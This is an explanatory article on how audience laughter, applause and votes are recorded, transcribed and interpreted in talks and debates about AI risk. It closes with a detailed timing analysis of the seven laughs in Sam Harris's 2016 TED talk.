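# Audience laughter, applause and live votes in recorded AI risk talks and debates

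## What audience reactions do recordings of AI risk talks preserve?

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. Most arguments for taking it seriously concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The worry is usually that such a system would harm people while pursuing other goals, without hating them. The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, compared the danger to the way people treat ants. People don't hate ants, but builders destroy an anthill when they want the ground under it. Researchers make the case at length in books and technical papers, but lay audiences more often hear it in a talk or debate, where a speaker has a few minutes and no mathematics. The recording then reaches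 far more people than the hall could hold. Harris's talk had about 6.2 million views on TED's page by May 2024.

Those recordings also preserve room reactions, which are audience responses such as laughing, clapping, standing, raising hands or voting. Viewers have argued about what some of these reactions mean, and four cases are the best documented. Harris drew several laughs at TEDSummit in June 2016 before reaching a grim conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked since 2001 on how to keep a powerful AI from killing everyone, gave a six-minute TED talk in 2023. People laughed during the talk, and many stood afterward. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked a Toronto audience to vote on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat, both before and after a debate. In March 2026 an audience at Harvard University took a before-and-after survey on AI risk.

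### Kinds of room reaction

Laughter is the least deliberate of these reactions. It can be matched to an exact moment in the recording, but it isn't a statement of opinion. Someone who laughs at a line about extinction may think the idea is absurd or may like the joke, and both laughs sound much the same.

Clapping is more of a choice than laughing. In the middle of a talk, it can mark approval of a particular sentence. At the end, it is almost compulsory, and even people who think the speaker is entirely wrong usually clap. A standing ovation distinguishes people's reactions a little better, because each person has to get up in view of everyone behind them, and an observer could count them if the shot is wide enough. But the recording doesn't show why they stood. Some people stand because the row in front has blocked their view, and others may be applauding the argument or the speaker's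 nerve.

A show of hands, unlike laughter or applause, lets each person answer a question, but friends and colleagues can see the answer. Often nobody counts the hands, and the recorded figure is the host's guess from the stage. Paper or phone ballots let people answer privately and give an exact total. If organisers put a code on each ballot, they can also link each person's answers from before and after the event.

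Listeners can match a laugh to the sentence that prompted it, but laughter doesn't show where the audience stands on a particular question. A vote does, though the ballot doesn't show whether the voter changed their mind or which speaker or sentence persuaded them.

The Munk Debate was an Oxford-style debate, a formal debate in which speakers argue for and against a set motion and the audience votes. The name comes from the Oxford Union, a student society whose members vote at the end of a debate by choosing which door to leave through. Modern public series often hold two votes. The moderator reads out the motion and takes the first vote. The two sides, usually with two speakers each, then make opening statements, respond to each other and close, and the audience votes on the same motion again. Organisers often award the win to the side that gained support between the votes, which may not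 be the side with the majority.

### From the hall to the video

Whether a recording captures laughter depends first on the microphones. Speakers often wear a headset microphone close to the mouth, which picks up the hall only faintly. TED's *Video prep + production*, a guide for local organisers of TEDx events, tells them to set up microphones for the audience as well as for speakers and hosts, so that viewers can sense the crowd's reactions. QSC's *Broadcast mixing tips*, advice from an audio equipment maker, notes that a sound can be loud in the venue but missing from the broadcast mix.

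Even when a room has audience microphones, they record it unevenly. Bobby Owsinski, who wrote a handbook for recording engineers, warns that an audience's true sound is hard to capture. The peaks are sudden, and some microphones also pick up private conversations nearby. A few people laughing under a microphone may therefore sound louder than a whole block of seats at the back. If the crew records the audience on separate tracks, an engineer can align them with the stage sound afterwards, as the trade magazine Mix explains. The engineer can also turn those tracks up or down, so the loudness of a laugh in the finished video is partly the engineer's choice, and comparing the loudness of laughs from two events is nearly worthless.

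Video also misses some audience reactions. TED's *Video editing* advises TEDx editors to rely mainly on the most engaging shot, usually a medium close-up of the speaker, which leaves a show of hands out of frame. Some crews do prepare for reaction shots. Streaming Media's *How Be Inspired Films Shoots Conferences the TED Way* describes TEDx events where the crew puts a light blue wash over the audience so that the cameras can pick people out. Even then, the editor chooses which audience members appear, so their reactions may not represent the whole room.

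Editors also shape the timing. StudioDaily's *A Shift to FCPX Keeps the Virally Famous Talks in Constant Rotation* (2014) describes how TED's editors cut each talk with notes from TED's curators and the speaker. They try to keep their edits invisible, according to TED's *10 tips for editing video*, which helps viewers but makes laughter harder to time accurately. Four seconds of laughter on the video may have been six in the hall, and time could be missing wherever the camera changes during the laughter.

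### From the video to the transcript

TED's transcripts are an obvious place to start because they are much quicker to search than video and mark audience reactions with "(Laughter)" and "(Applause)". TED supplies the original transcripts for its own talks, while volunteers transcribe many of the TEDx ones. Under the rules in Amara's *How to transcribe*, a tutorial on a subtitling site, volunteers put laughter, music and applause in parentheses for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, and describe any other sound that is essential to understanding the talk. Each caption stays up for one to seven seconds. If applause lasts longer, the label appears for the first three seconds, and the transcriber then indicates where the applause ends.

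The tutorial doesn't specify how many people must laugh before a subtitler marks laughter. Other volunteers check the subtitles. TED's *Guidelines* require at least two people for each set, and Amara's *Getting started with TED Translators* adds that a reviewer must have subtitled at least five talks and that a language coordinator gives final approval. These checks should catch a misheard word but are less likely to catch an unmarked chuckle, since two careful people can disagree about whether a chuckle counts.

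A "(Laughter)" mark tells a reader only that a transcriber heard laughter at about that point, not how many people laughed, how loudly, for how long or in what tone. The mark is the same whether the whole hall laughed loudly or a few people in the front rows laughed nervously. A missing mark is even weaker evidence, because many transcribers work in "clean verbatim", which under James Madison University's guidelines omits most non-speech sounds and makes laughter optional.

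Automatic captions vary by system. YouTube's have labelled applause, laughter and music since 2017, but they give a chuckle and a roar of laughter the same label. *Adding Sound Effect Information to YouTube Captions* (Chaudhuri, 2017) describes how a neural network uses a short sliding window of the soundtrack to estimate, a hundred times per second, how likely each of the three sounds is to be present. Captions based on the raw estimates would flicker, so a modified version of the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way of finding the most probable sequence of states, divides the track into stretches where each sound is either on or off.

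The labels are sometimes wrong. In the developers' pilot study, users who could hear the soundtrack ignored the errors, but those who could not hear it took wrong labels for real sounds. Anyone who reads a transcript without playing the video is equally vulnerable to these errors.

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech-recognition model, tends to omit audience reactions. Its documentation on Mintlify lists symbols for the software to suppress, including music notes, brackets and stage directions in parentheses. *Filter out non_speech_tokens in suppressed tokens* (jordimas, 2024) brought the same default to faster-whisper, another version of the software. A Whisper transcript of Yudkowsky's TED talk that circulated online leaves out the laughter and applause heard in the recording.

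Whisper can also transcribe words that nobody said. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2025), it produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 clips without speech. About a quarter of those outputs were "thank you", which can look real in a transcript because speakers say it just before an audience claps. The study excluded clips with human voices, so the 40.3% figure doesn't show how Whisper handles laughter. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Whisper also produces false applause labels. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes the model still writing sentences over audio with no speech, and measures the fault on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds. The presence or absence of a reaction label in a Whisper transcript is therefore weak evidence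 until someone checks the recording.

### Working from a recording

Listening means going back to the video and noting each reaction's time and length, the words just before it, and the speaker's pause. The first laugh Harris gets is a convenient example because a copy of TED's captions survives with a start time and a duration for every line. Harris has asked what could stop people from improving their machines, and suggested a nuclear war and a global pandemic. The captions continue as follows, with times in seconds.

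| Caption | Appears | Disappears |
|---|---|---|
| "An asteroid impact?" | 122.32 | 123.64 |
| "Justin Bieber becoming president of the United States?" | 125.64 | 128.22 |
| "(Laughter)" | 128.24 | 130.52 |
| "The point is, something would have to…" | 132.76 | 136.68 |

Harris paused for about two seconds before the punchline, a little longer than the gaps between the earlier catastrophes, and for about four and a half seconds after it. These caption times are approximate, since a caption can stay on screen after the words have ended.

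The 2.28 seconds that the laughter caption stays up is only its display time, not a measure of how long the laugh lasted. Four of the talk's seven laughter captions disappear 24 milliseconds before Harris's next line appears, and the same gap separates many ordinary lines of speech in the file. In those four places, the length of the caption depends on when Harris resumed speaking, and the audience may well have still been laughing. The captions don't show whether the laugh after the Bieber joke lasted the whole four and a half seconds or only one. Only the soundtrack can show that, and only for the edited version.

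Timestamps also depend on the version of the video. The web page that carries these captions shows the laugh at 2:20, but 128.24 seconds is 2:08. The twelve-second difference starts at the first line of the talk, presumably because of the opening titles. If a note gives a time without naming the version, the next person can end up at the wrong line.

The words before a laugh also help show whether the speaker invited it. A reaction is invited when the speaker's wording or timing calls for laughter or applause. Harris invited his laugh by listing three real catastrophes and then a pop star, and he stopped talking while people enjoyed the joke. When people laugh or clap without such a cue, the reaction is uninvited and needs another explanation. Both kinds get the same mark in a transcript, so readers have to tell them apart by the words and the pause.

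Applause at the end of a talk is harder to time than any of the laughs. The last caption in the file for Harris's talk, "(Applause)", stays on screen for 5.1 seconds. The audience may have stopped clapping then, or the editor may have faded out the applause.

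## What do laughter and applause reveal about listeners, and do they sway others?

Researchers have studied applause much more closely than laughter, mostly at political speeches, where people clap often and footage is available from television. None of that work concerns AI risk, but it explains how speakers invite a reaction, which a viewer needs to know before deciding that laughter or applause was uninvited.

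### How speakers invite applause

In the 1980s the British sociologist Max Atkinson compared political speeches with ordinary conversation. People in a conversation usually predict when the other person will finish a sentence and start speaking then, rather than waiting for silence. Bull (2016), in *Claps and Claptrap*, explains how Atkinson applied this idea to applause. Few people want to clap alone, so a crowd needs to know in advance when a sentence will end, and some phrasings make the end easy to predict.

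A list of three is one such device. When Tony Blair gave his priorities for government in 1996 as "education, education and education", listeners could tell from the "and" that the next word would be the last. According to Atkinson, though, speakers use contrasts far more often than any other device. In 1997, for example, Blair said that health care should depend on "need not wealth". A contrast works best when the second half matches the first in length and structure, because people can then tell where it will end. If it is too short, they don't have time to react.

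Atkinson had picked the examples, so they may not have been typical. John Heritage and David Greatbatch (1986) avoided this problem by analysing all 476 speeches televised from the British Conservative, Labour and Liberal conferences of 1981. Contrasts accounted for 33.2% of the collective applause and lists for 12.6%. Five other devices, such as posing a puzzle and solving it, brought the total to 68%. The pattern was much the same across parties and regardless of how popular the message was.

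Those figures show how much of the applause followed a device, but not how often a device gets applause. Attacks on opponents allow a better comparison because their content is similar. Audiences applauded 71% of the attacks that used one of the seven devices and 29% of those that didn't. Delivery mattered too. For lines that used a device, Heritage and Greatbatch checked whether the speaker looked at the audience near the end, got louder, gestured, or changed pitch or rhythm. More than half of the lines with at least two of these features got applause, compared with fewer than 5% of the lines with none. Speakers probably save their best phrasing and delivery for lines they expect people to like, so the content may explain some of the applause.

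Silence is hard to interpret. An audience may fully accept a claim about AI and still not clap, because the speaker made it halfway through a long sentence and kept going.

Audiences also respond differently from country to country, so a quiet crowd in one may be just as impressed as a noisy crowd in another. In speeches from Japan's 2005 election, where candidates more often asked for support outright, the seven devices accounted for only 29% of the collective applause. At 11 speeches by Barack Obama and Mitt Romney in 2012, cheering made up 63% of audience responses and applause only 12%.

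### Applause that nobody invited

Audiences sometimes clap when the speaker clearly meant to continue. In the 1996 speech, Blair mentioned the right to join a trade union and was moving on to his next clause when the Labour audience interrupted with applause. Nothing in his wording or manner had invited it. Bull thinks the audience was endorsing the policy, which is plausible given the party's long ties to the unions.

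In *By invitation only?*, Bull and Wells (2002) studied applause in 15 speeches that British party leaders gave between 1996 and 2000. They classed 86% of the applause as invited and 14% as uninvited, and two people coding separately agreed closely (a reliability of 0.94). But three quarters of the uninvited applause followed a contrast, a list or another standard device. In 1999, for example, the Conservative leader William Hague accused Labour politicians of saying one thing and doing another. He then visibly took a breath to go on, but the audience clapped because the contrast was complete.

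Uninvited applause can come from strong feeling about the content or from a misread cue, and only the first kind is much evidence of what listeners believe.

Timing helps coders tell invited from uninvited applause. Bull and Wells found that invited applause usually fitted neatly around the speaker's words, while uninvited applause almost always came late, interrupted the speaker or started raggedly. Even in a well-rehearsed speech, applause is often imperfectly timed. The Independent's *Revealed*, an account of a conference talk by two University of York researchers, reports that 61% of applause was fully synchronised in a sample of six speeches. Partly for this reason, Bull (2003), in *Invited and uninvited applause in political speeches*, argues that Atkinson gave rhetorical devices too much credit.

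The sociologist Steven Clayman distinguished between listeners who decide independently to respond and those who wait to see what others do. The way a reaction starts can also suggest which of these happened. When many people decide independently, the sound begins as a burst and quickly reaches full volume. When they watch each other, a few people start and the rest join in gradually. Clayman found that booing usually starts this way.

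These clues should usually apply to laughter too. Bull counts jokes among the devices that invite a response, and a speaker who has just told one will often pause and hold still. If the speaker is still gesturing or drawing breath when a few people start to laugh, the laugh is probably uninvited. Deadpan humour is an exception, because the speaker acts as if nothing funny has happened. The clues are also unusable if the editor has cut to another shot or trimmed the pause.

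### How clapping spreads

Once a few people are clapping, others follow, which matters when judging a talk's success by the length of its applause. Mann, Faria and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of audience applause*, filmed 107 students at the University of Leeds in six groups of 13 to 20. Each group heard two presentations by other students. On average, the first person started clapping 2.1 seconds after a presentation ended, the last person joined in 2.9 seconds later, and the applause lasted 6.1 seconds.

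Mann and colleagues then compared several explanations for when each person started. People might have started independently, copied their neighbours, waited until a critical number had joined in, or responded to the share of the whole room that was clapping. The last explanation fitted best:

chance of starting, per second = 2.15 × share of the audience already clapping

In a group of 20 with one person clapping, each of the others joins in at a rate of about 0.11 per second. Once half the group is clapping, the rate rises to about 1.1 per second, so someone who is still quiet will typically start within a second or so. Where people sat made no difference, presumably because they were responding to the volume of the clapping rather than to what they could see.

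People also became more likely to stop clapping as others stopped. After each clap, a person's chance of stopping was 0.63 times the share of clappers who had already stopped, plus a small amount that grew with the number of claps the person had made but never exceeded 0.05. Once half had stopped, each remaining clapper therefore had roughly a one in three chance of stopping after each clap. Before anyone had stopped, the chance was at most 0.05, so the applause continued until someone happened to stop.

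When Mann and colleagues ran this model 10,000 times, most rounds of applause came to between 9 and 15 claps per person, but some went past 30, even though the imaginary talk was the same in every run. The counts from the 12 real presentations all fell within the range that the model produced 95% of the time. One talk may therefore get twice as much applause as another only because nobody in its audience wanted to stop first.

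Some of the variation came from differences between the students. Those who were quick to clap for the first presentation tended to be quick to clap for the second (a rank correlation of 0.53).

The experiment used small groups and polite applause for presenters who weren't famous. Applause could work differently in a large hall with the speaker's admirers in the front rows, and standing ovations almost certainly do. People can hear clapping from anywhere in a room, but they notice others standing mainly by sight, so the rows in front of them probably matter much more in a standing ovation.

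### What a laugh can mean

The neuroscientist Robert Provine first tried to study laughter by showing people comedy in a laboratory, but they didn't laugh much. According to Edge's *SCIENCE TIMES FINDINGS* (2007), he then observed thousands of laughs on pavements and in shopping malls. Between 80% and 90% of them followed ordinary remarks such as "I'll see you guys later". First Things' *Why Do We Laugh?* reports that Provine also found speakers laugh about 46% more often than their listeners. He concluded that laughter has more to do with relationships than with humour.

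The Conversation (2016) reports that people are up to 30 times more likely to laugh in a group than alone. It also describes a study, led by Gregory Bryant of UCLA, in which listeners from 24 societies heard short clips of two people laughing together and judged whether the pair were friends or strangers. The results suggested that outsiders can learn something about how close people are from hearing them laugh together.

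Provine's 80–90% figure doesn't apply directly to a talk. Friends chatting on a pavement take turns and laugh at their own remarks, whereas a lecture audience mostly laughs at the remarks of one speaker, who has often planned the jokes. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a laugh means someone said something funny.

Laughter can also come from distress. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Fourteen of them clearly laughed or smiled nervously, and three had uncontrollable fits of laughter. In interviews afterwards, the men were anxious to explain that they hadn't enjoyed hurting anyone. An observer who heard only the laughter could easily have thought they had.

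Milgram's experiments showed that people can laugh while badly upset, but not how often lecture audiences do so. His subjects were under far more pressure than people listening to a talk, because they thought they were hurting a stranger at that moment, while a conference audience is hearing about a possible future.

Older theories suggest two explanations for a laugh in a talk about AI risk besides amusement, discomfort and bonding. Herbert Spencer and Sigmund Freud thought that laughter releases tension, so people would laugh when a threat turns out to be harmless or the mood lightens. Thomas Hobbes connected laughter with a sudden feeling of superiority, which would explain why people laugh at a claim they find ridiculous.

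| Explanation | Sign that would favour it | What else could produce the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | The laugh follows a punchline and a pause, and may turn into applause | Politeness towards someone who has plainly just told a joke |
| Relief | The laugh comes when the speaker lightens the tone after a tense passage | An ordinary joke, since speakers often put one there |
| Discomfort | Scattered laughter follows a grim statement with no joke in it | Some listeners taking the statement for deadpan humour |
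| Bonding | People laugh at a shared reference or a banal remark | Amusement at an in-joke |
| Derision | Jeering comes with the laugh, or people laugh at a claim the speaker means seriously | Nerves, or wording that was funny by accident |

In *Laughter and effective presidential leadership*, Stewart, Dye and Senior (2024) review research in which an individual's sing-song laughter could convey amusement, contempt or pleasure at someone else's misfortune, while grunt-like laughter went with more aggressive remarks. But they conclude that group laughter doesn't seem to carry these finer distinctions. Someone listening to a recording of 500 people laughing will therefore easily recognise the laughter but can't tell much more from its sound.

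A laugh is fairly good evidence that a listener felt something, even when nobody can tell what. *Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response*, a study of the first Clinton–Trump debate in 2016, describes laughter as a ["costly signal"] because it involves the voice and face and comes with real physical and emotional change. It suggests that applause, which takes only the hands and arms, may be a less reliable sign of how involved each person is. To learn what the laughter meant, someone would have to ask the people who laughed, preferably soon afterwards, and some of them won't know.

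### Does hearing an audience change a listener's judgement?

People who watch a recording hear the original audience react, and psychologists have tested whether such reactions influence them. In an early experiment, Danny Axsom, Suzanne Yates and Shelly Chaiken had people listen to arguments about whether to use prison or probation. As Stewart and colleagues describe it, some listeners also heard an audience applaud enthusiastically and cheer, while others heard polite applause with occasional derisive shouts. Listeners tended to use a shortcut, taking other people's approval as a sign that the argument was right.

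Because the less enthusiastic version included jeers, the comparison can't show whether the cheering helped the speaker or the jeering hurt them. Another experiment hints that the jeering mattered more. *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates* (Davis, Bowers and Memon, 2011) describes a study in which people watched singers on the German version of *Pop Idol* with a graph that supposedly showed a previous audience's opinion. A negative graph lowered their ratings of the performance, while a positive graph left the ratings about the same as a neutral one did. Singing contests differ greatly from policy arguments, but if the pattern holds more widely, a hostile audience would hurt a speaker more than a friendly one would help.

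It also matters whose reaction people think they are hearing. Platow, Haslam and colleagues (2005), in *It's not funny if they're laughing*, played people a recording with or without canned laughter and led them to believe the audience was either from their own group or from another. People laughed more and for longer, and rated the material as funnier, when they thought the laughter came from their own group. Laughter from outsiders didn't have this effect. The Medical Republic describes a more recent study in which Dutch listeners tended to rate laughter as more positive when they believed it came from their own group, but Japanese listeners didn't.

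Viewers of a TED talk may be more likely to join in the laughter if they think of the audience as people like themselves than if they think of it as a crowd of rich technology enthusiasts. But Platow and colleagues measured laughter and how funny people found the material, and people can enjoy a joke about extinction without changing their minds about the risk.

*Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007) reports four experiments in which audience reactions produced large shifts in how viewers judged candidates' debate performance. In two of them, people watched a presidential debate either intact or with the candidates' best one-liners or the audience's reactions to them edited out. In the third, participants saw on screen what they thought were their fellow viewers' opinions. In the fourth, they watched a debate live alongside people whom the researchers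 had secretly told how to react. The edited versions are especially relevant to recorded talks because they could remove the audience's response while leaving the candidates' words unchanged.

Stewart and colleagues note that the experiments on the 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale didn't separate laughter from applause, or either of them from the moderator's own response. Another experiment showed participants excerpts from the same debate with a fake opinion graph. Davis and colleagues worry that these participants had little reason to form a careful opinion, because the debate was old and they could no longer vote for either candidate.

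Davis and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a live broadcast. On 29 April 2010, 150 students in two lecture theatres watched the last of that year's three British election debates. Both groups saw a moving line that supposedly showed the reactions of undecided voters. In fact, an experimenter was controlling it to favour Gordon Brown in one room and Nick Clegg in the other. In the room where the line favoured Brown, 47% thought he had won and 35% chose Clegg. In the other room, 79% chose Clegg and 9% chose Brown. Only 13% of the students said they were sure that someone had manipulated the line.

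The participants still drew on their own opinions. The candidate they had preferred beforehand was the best predictor of who they thought had won, and the line had a separate effect. It also changed which candidate they wanted as prime minister and how they intended to vote. A line that rises and falls for 90 minutes is a much more constant and explicit signal than a few laughs, so laughter is unlikely to have an effect this large.

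Stewart and colleagues tested the effect of laughter by itself, using a 1984 CBS news story, nearly six minutes long, that included three of Reagan's quips. The three laughs lasted only 5.46 seconds in total. One group saw the original, a second saw a version with the laughter turned down to just under half its volume, and a third saw a version without it. Among 283 students, average ratings of Reagan's warmth were 25.9 out of 30 with the original laughter, 23.4 with it turned down and 23.6 without it. Ratings of his competence didn't differ significantly.

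The striking result for quieter laughter, the kind of adjustment sound engineers make whenever they mix a talk, was not replicated in a second study. In that preregistered study of 651 people with a wider range of ages, Stewart and colleagues found that removing the laughter made no significant difference to ratings of Reagan's warmth, competence or charisma, although viewers became angrier after watching the version without any laughter than after the original. The researchers think the older participants already had firm opinions of Reagan. That may be right, but the first result may also have been a fluke, and the second study deserves more weight because it was larger and preregistered.

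People may also reason sensibly from an audience's reaction. *Evaluating Arguments From the Reaction of the Audience* (Mercier and Strickland, 2012) reports online experiments with 491 people, who were told about a conversation but not the argument made in it, and were asked whether the argument was likely to be good. When the listener had disagreed at first and was then convinced, 96% of participants said it was. When the listener had agreed all along, only 36% did, and most of the others said they couldn't tell. Participants also considered expertise. If a physicist convinced a layperson but another physicist objected, 53% thought the argument was probably poor.

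On this evidence, viewers should give little weight to cheers from a speaker's existing supporters and more to a sceptical expert who is persuaded. But viewers of a recording usually can't tell which of these people they are hearing, whereas participants in the experiments knew what the listener had believed beforehand.

The best-supported effect of hearing laughter in a recorded talk on AI risk is that the speaker's jokes seem funnier, at least to viewers who identify with the audience. Laughter is also likely to affect how viewers judge the speaker's performance, especially if the speaker and the subject are both new to them. There is only weak evidence that a few laughs would change anyone's opinion of the risk itself. The experiments also used reactions with a fairly obvious meaning, such as cheers, jeers and laughter at a politician's quip. Laughter at a sincere warning about extinction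 is harder to interpret. One viewer may conclude that the audience found the idea absurd, and another that the speaker is likeable.

### Do laughter and applause go with winning a debate?

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, compared audiences' reactions during debates with the same audiences' votes. They collected transcripts of 108 Intelligence Squared debates held in the United States between September 2006 and September 2015, on subjects ranging from foreign policy to organic food. The side whose share of the vote grew more during the debate won. The transcripts marked laughter and applause, so the researchers could count how much each side received in the opening speeches, the discussion and the closing statements.

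The eventual winners and losers got similar reactions during the opening speeches. In the discussion, which lasted about half an hour, the winners tended to get more laughter. A gap that large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times if there were no real difference (p < 0.001). The winners also tended to get more applause for their closing statements, but that result was borderline (p = 0.05). With six comparisons (two kinds of reaction in each of three rounds), one borderline result could easily be luck, but luck is a much less plausible explanation for the laughter result.

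Zhang and colleagues also tested whether counts of laughter and applause could predict the winner. They fitted a statistical model to all the debates except one, used it to predict the one left out, and repeated this for every debate. The model was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Excluding three ties, there were 105 debates over nine years, so the model picked the winner in about 63 of them, roughly ten more than guessing would.

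A model based on what the debaters talked about did slightly better, at 63% to 65%. The winners were more likely to take up points that their opponents had raised during the discussion, usually to challenge them. This suggests that laughter and winning may go together partly because a quick reply can both get a laugh and weaken the opponent's case. In that case, the laugh needn't have persuaded anyone. Laughter may also have made the debaters more likeable and won votes directly, and the transcripts can't separate the two explanations.

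The counts also don't distinguish laughing with a debater from laughing at one. Zhang and colleagues treated all laughter as a positive reaction, which is reasonable for a contest full of prepared jokes and retorts but riskier for a speaker trying to frighten people. Their result also depends on totals for whole rounds across more than a hundred debates, so it is little help in interpreting a single laugh in a single talk.

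## What did Sam Harris's audience laugh at in 2016?

TED's edited video of Harris's TEDSummit talk lasts 14 minutes and 27 seconds. The transcript marks laughter seven times and applause once, at the end. Another version of TED's English subtitles words a few lines differently but marks laughter and applause in the same places.

The table lists the seven laughs. The times come from the caption file, not the web page. The pause is the gap between the caption before the laugh and Harris's next line, which is roughly how long he gave people to laugh.

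| Time | Line before the laugh | Target of the joke | Pause | Invited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:08 | "Justin Bieber becoming president of the United States?" | A pop star | 4.5 s | Yes |
| 6:45 | "And then we have a chicken." | Human pride in being clever | 2.0 s | Yes |
| 6:48 | "Sorry, a chicken." | The same | 1.3 s | Probably |
| 6:53 | "…more depressing than it needs to be." | The gloom of the talk | 2.7 s | Yes |
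| 8:50 | "…the whole world could be like Burning Man." | Life without work | 3.4 s | Yes |
| 10:26 | "…don't worry your pretty little head about it." | AI researchers who reassure the public | 1.4 s | Yes, by its wording |
| 12:24 | "…before you stick it inside your head." | A plan to implant AI in people's brains | 2.1 s | Yes |

### The seven jokes

The Bieber joke comes at the end of a list of catastrophes, none of them caused by AI. Harris's point was that progress will continue unless something destroys civilisation first.

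The next three laughs came within about ten seconds, all from one running joke. Harris asked the audience to imagine a scale of intelligence with the mathematician John von Neumann near the top, then "you and me", then a chicken. The words alone are barely funny, but in the Japanese subtitles he places the chicken "around here" and then, with an apology, "around here" again. He was evidently showing positions on a slide. The chicken presumably appeared too close to "you and me" at first, and the correction moved it further away. That would explain his next line, that he saw no reason to make the talk more depressing than necessary.

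The wrong position seems more likely to have been part of a rehearsed joke than a real mistake that Harris recovered from with a quick remark, since the remark came only 1.3 seconds later and fits the slide so well.

Of the lines that got a laugh, the "depressing" one comes closest to the danger itself. Amusement is enough to explain the laugh, because the line ended the chicken joke, which the audience had already laughed at twice. Some people may have laughed from discomfort or relief, since Harris was admitting that he had brought bad news.

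Burning Man is a festival of art and partying in the Nevada desert, and the joke probably worked partly because people at a TED event knew its reputation. Harris had asked the audience to imagine the best case, in which a perfectly safe superintelligence did all the work and people were "free to play Frisbee". About forty seconds later, he warned that a few trillionaires might keep the new wealth while everyone else was "free to starve", and the transcript marks no laughter at this second use of "free to".

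Before the sixth laugh, Harris quoted a researcher who had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a joke about people who share Harris's concern. He then paused for about 1.2 seconds, but the transcript marks no reaction. The laugh came after his retort, which likened the researcher's reassurance to patting someone on the head. So the audience laughed at the dismissal of the risk but, as far as the transcript shows, not at the joke about the people who worry. However, Harris delivered both lines and had no reason to help his opponent's joke get a laugh.

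The last joke the audience laughed at also mocked people who offer reassurance about AI. Some of them argue that AI will share human values because people will connect it directly to their brains. Harris replied that a technology's safety problems should usually be solved before anyone puts it in their head.

All seven laughs therefore seem to be invited. This judgement relies on the words and pauses, and words alone can be a poor guide. Chen and Lee (2017), in *Predicting Audience's Laughter Using Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a neural network to tell sentences that made TED audiences laugh from nearby sentences in the same talks. It was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for random guesses. The same kind of network scored 86.1% on a collection of written puns mixed with ordinary sentences. Much of what makes a TED audience laugh is evidently missing from the sentence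 itself, and may be in the build-up, the speaker's face or a picture. A laugh that looks uninvited in a transcript may therefore have had a cue that the reader can't see. This is hardly a problem with Harris's talk, because each laugh has a visible cue.

### What happened after the warnings

Several of Harris's lines about the danger of AI have no laughter mark after them. He said twice in the first forty seconds that AI could destroy humanity. At 3:21 he said that the slightest difference between the machines' goals and people's own "could destroy us". At 3:50, after describing how people treat ants, he suggested that machines might treat people "with similar disregard". Near the end, he said that humanity was building "some sort of god".

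The silence means less where Harris kept talking. After the first warning, the next caption begins almost immediately, and after the second there is a gap of less than half a second. Anyone who found those lines absurd had little chance to show it. The later warnings are better evidence:

| Line | Time | Pause | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "could ultimately destroy us" | 0:30 | Almost none | None |
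| A small divergence in goals "could destroy us" | 3:21 | 1.2 s | None |
| Machines might show "similar disregard" | 3:50 | 1.6 s | None |
| "Sorry, a chicken" | 6:47 | 1.3 s | Laughter |
| People are building "some sort of god" | 13:59 | 1.4 s | None |

The audience had about as much time to laugh after the comparison with ants as after the correction about the chicken, but the transcript marks laughter after the chicken and not after the ants. A few people may still have chuckled too quietly for the microphones or the transcriber to pick up. But the marks don't support the idea that the audience laughed at the warning.

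The timing of the laughs suggests the same thing. After the Bieber joke, the transcript marks no audience reaction for more than four and a half minutes, the longest gap between laughs in the talk. During that gap, Harris explained how machines might improve themselves beyond human control, made the comparison with ants and set out the three assumptions behind his argument. He also told the audience that many of them probably found the idea far-fetched, and sceptics could easily have laughed in agreement then.

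Harris followed several of his jokes immediately with a grim statement. After the audience laughed at the Bieber joke, he talked about the destruction of civilisation, and after they laughed at the Burning Man joke, he talked about mass unemployment. A viewer could easily misremember the order and think the audience laughed at the warnings.

### Is seven laughs a lot for a TED talk?

Humour researchers have collected large numbers of TED transcripts because the transcripts mark laughter, so the researchers don't have to decide what is funny. These collections can be used to estimate how many laughs a talk usually gets. Chen and Lee found 4,726 sentences with a laughter mark in 1,192 transcripts, or about 4.0 per talk. ROC HCI's *Multimodal Humor Understanding* describes a collection of 8,257 punchlines from 1,866 videos, about 4.4 per video. In *A Study on Instructional Humor*, Shoda and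 Yamanaka (2021) extracted 8,906 humorous sentences from 2,000 talks, about 4.5 per talk.

The three estimates aren't independent, since many of the same talks probably appear in all of them. They may also be a little low, because researchers discard some sentences when they clean their data. Still, Harris's seven laughs are clearly above the average of four or five.

Shoda and Yamanaka also compared the 50 most popular TED talks with the 50 least popular, using only talks of 15 to 20 minutes. The popular talks averaged about 13 laughs and the unpopular ones about 4. The count varied widely among the popular talks. One had 69 laughs, two had none, and the standard deviation was as large as the average. Harris's talk is slightly too short for that comparison, but its rate of about one laugh every two minutes falls between the two groups' averages.

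The timing of the laughs is a little less typical. In both of Shoda and Yamanaka's groups, laughter was most common early in the talk and then declined. Speakers often use a joke to get the audience's attention, whereas Harris waited more than two minutes for his first laugh, and six of the seven came after 6:45. Shoda (2022), in *Laughter Computing in TED Talks*, looked for patterns in 38 talks with more than 10 million views each. In 16% of them, separate clusters of laughter appeared at the start, in the middle and at the end, with an average of seven laughs per talk. Harris's laughs fit that pattern well, with one in the first 30% of the running time, four in the middle and two in the last 30%. (Shoda divided the talks by word count, but the result for Harris is unlikely to differ much.)

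Harris was applauded only at the end of his talk, which is also normal for TED. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Fostering User Engagement*, analysed the transcripts of 2,135 TED talks from 2006 to 2016 and found applause before the end in only 904 of them, or 42%.

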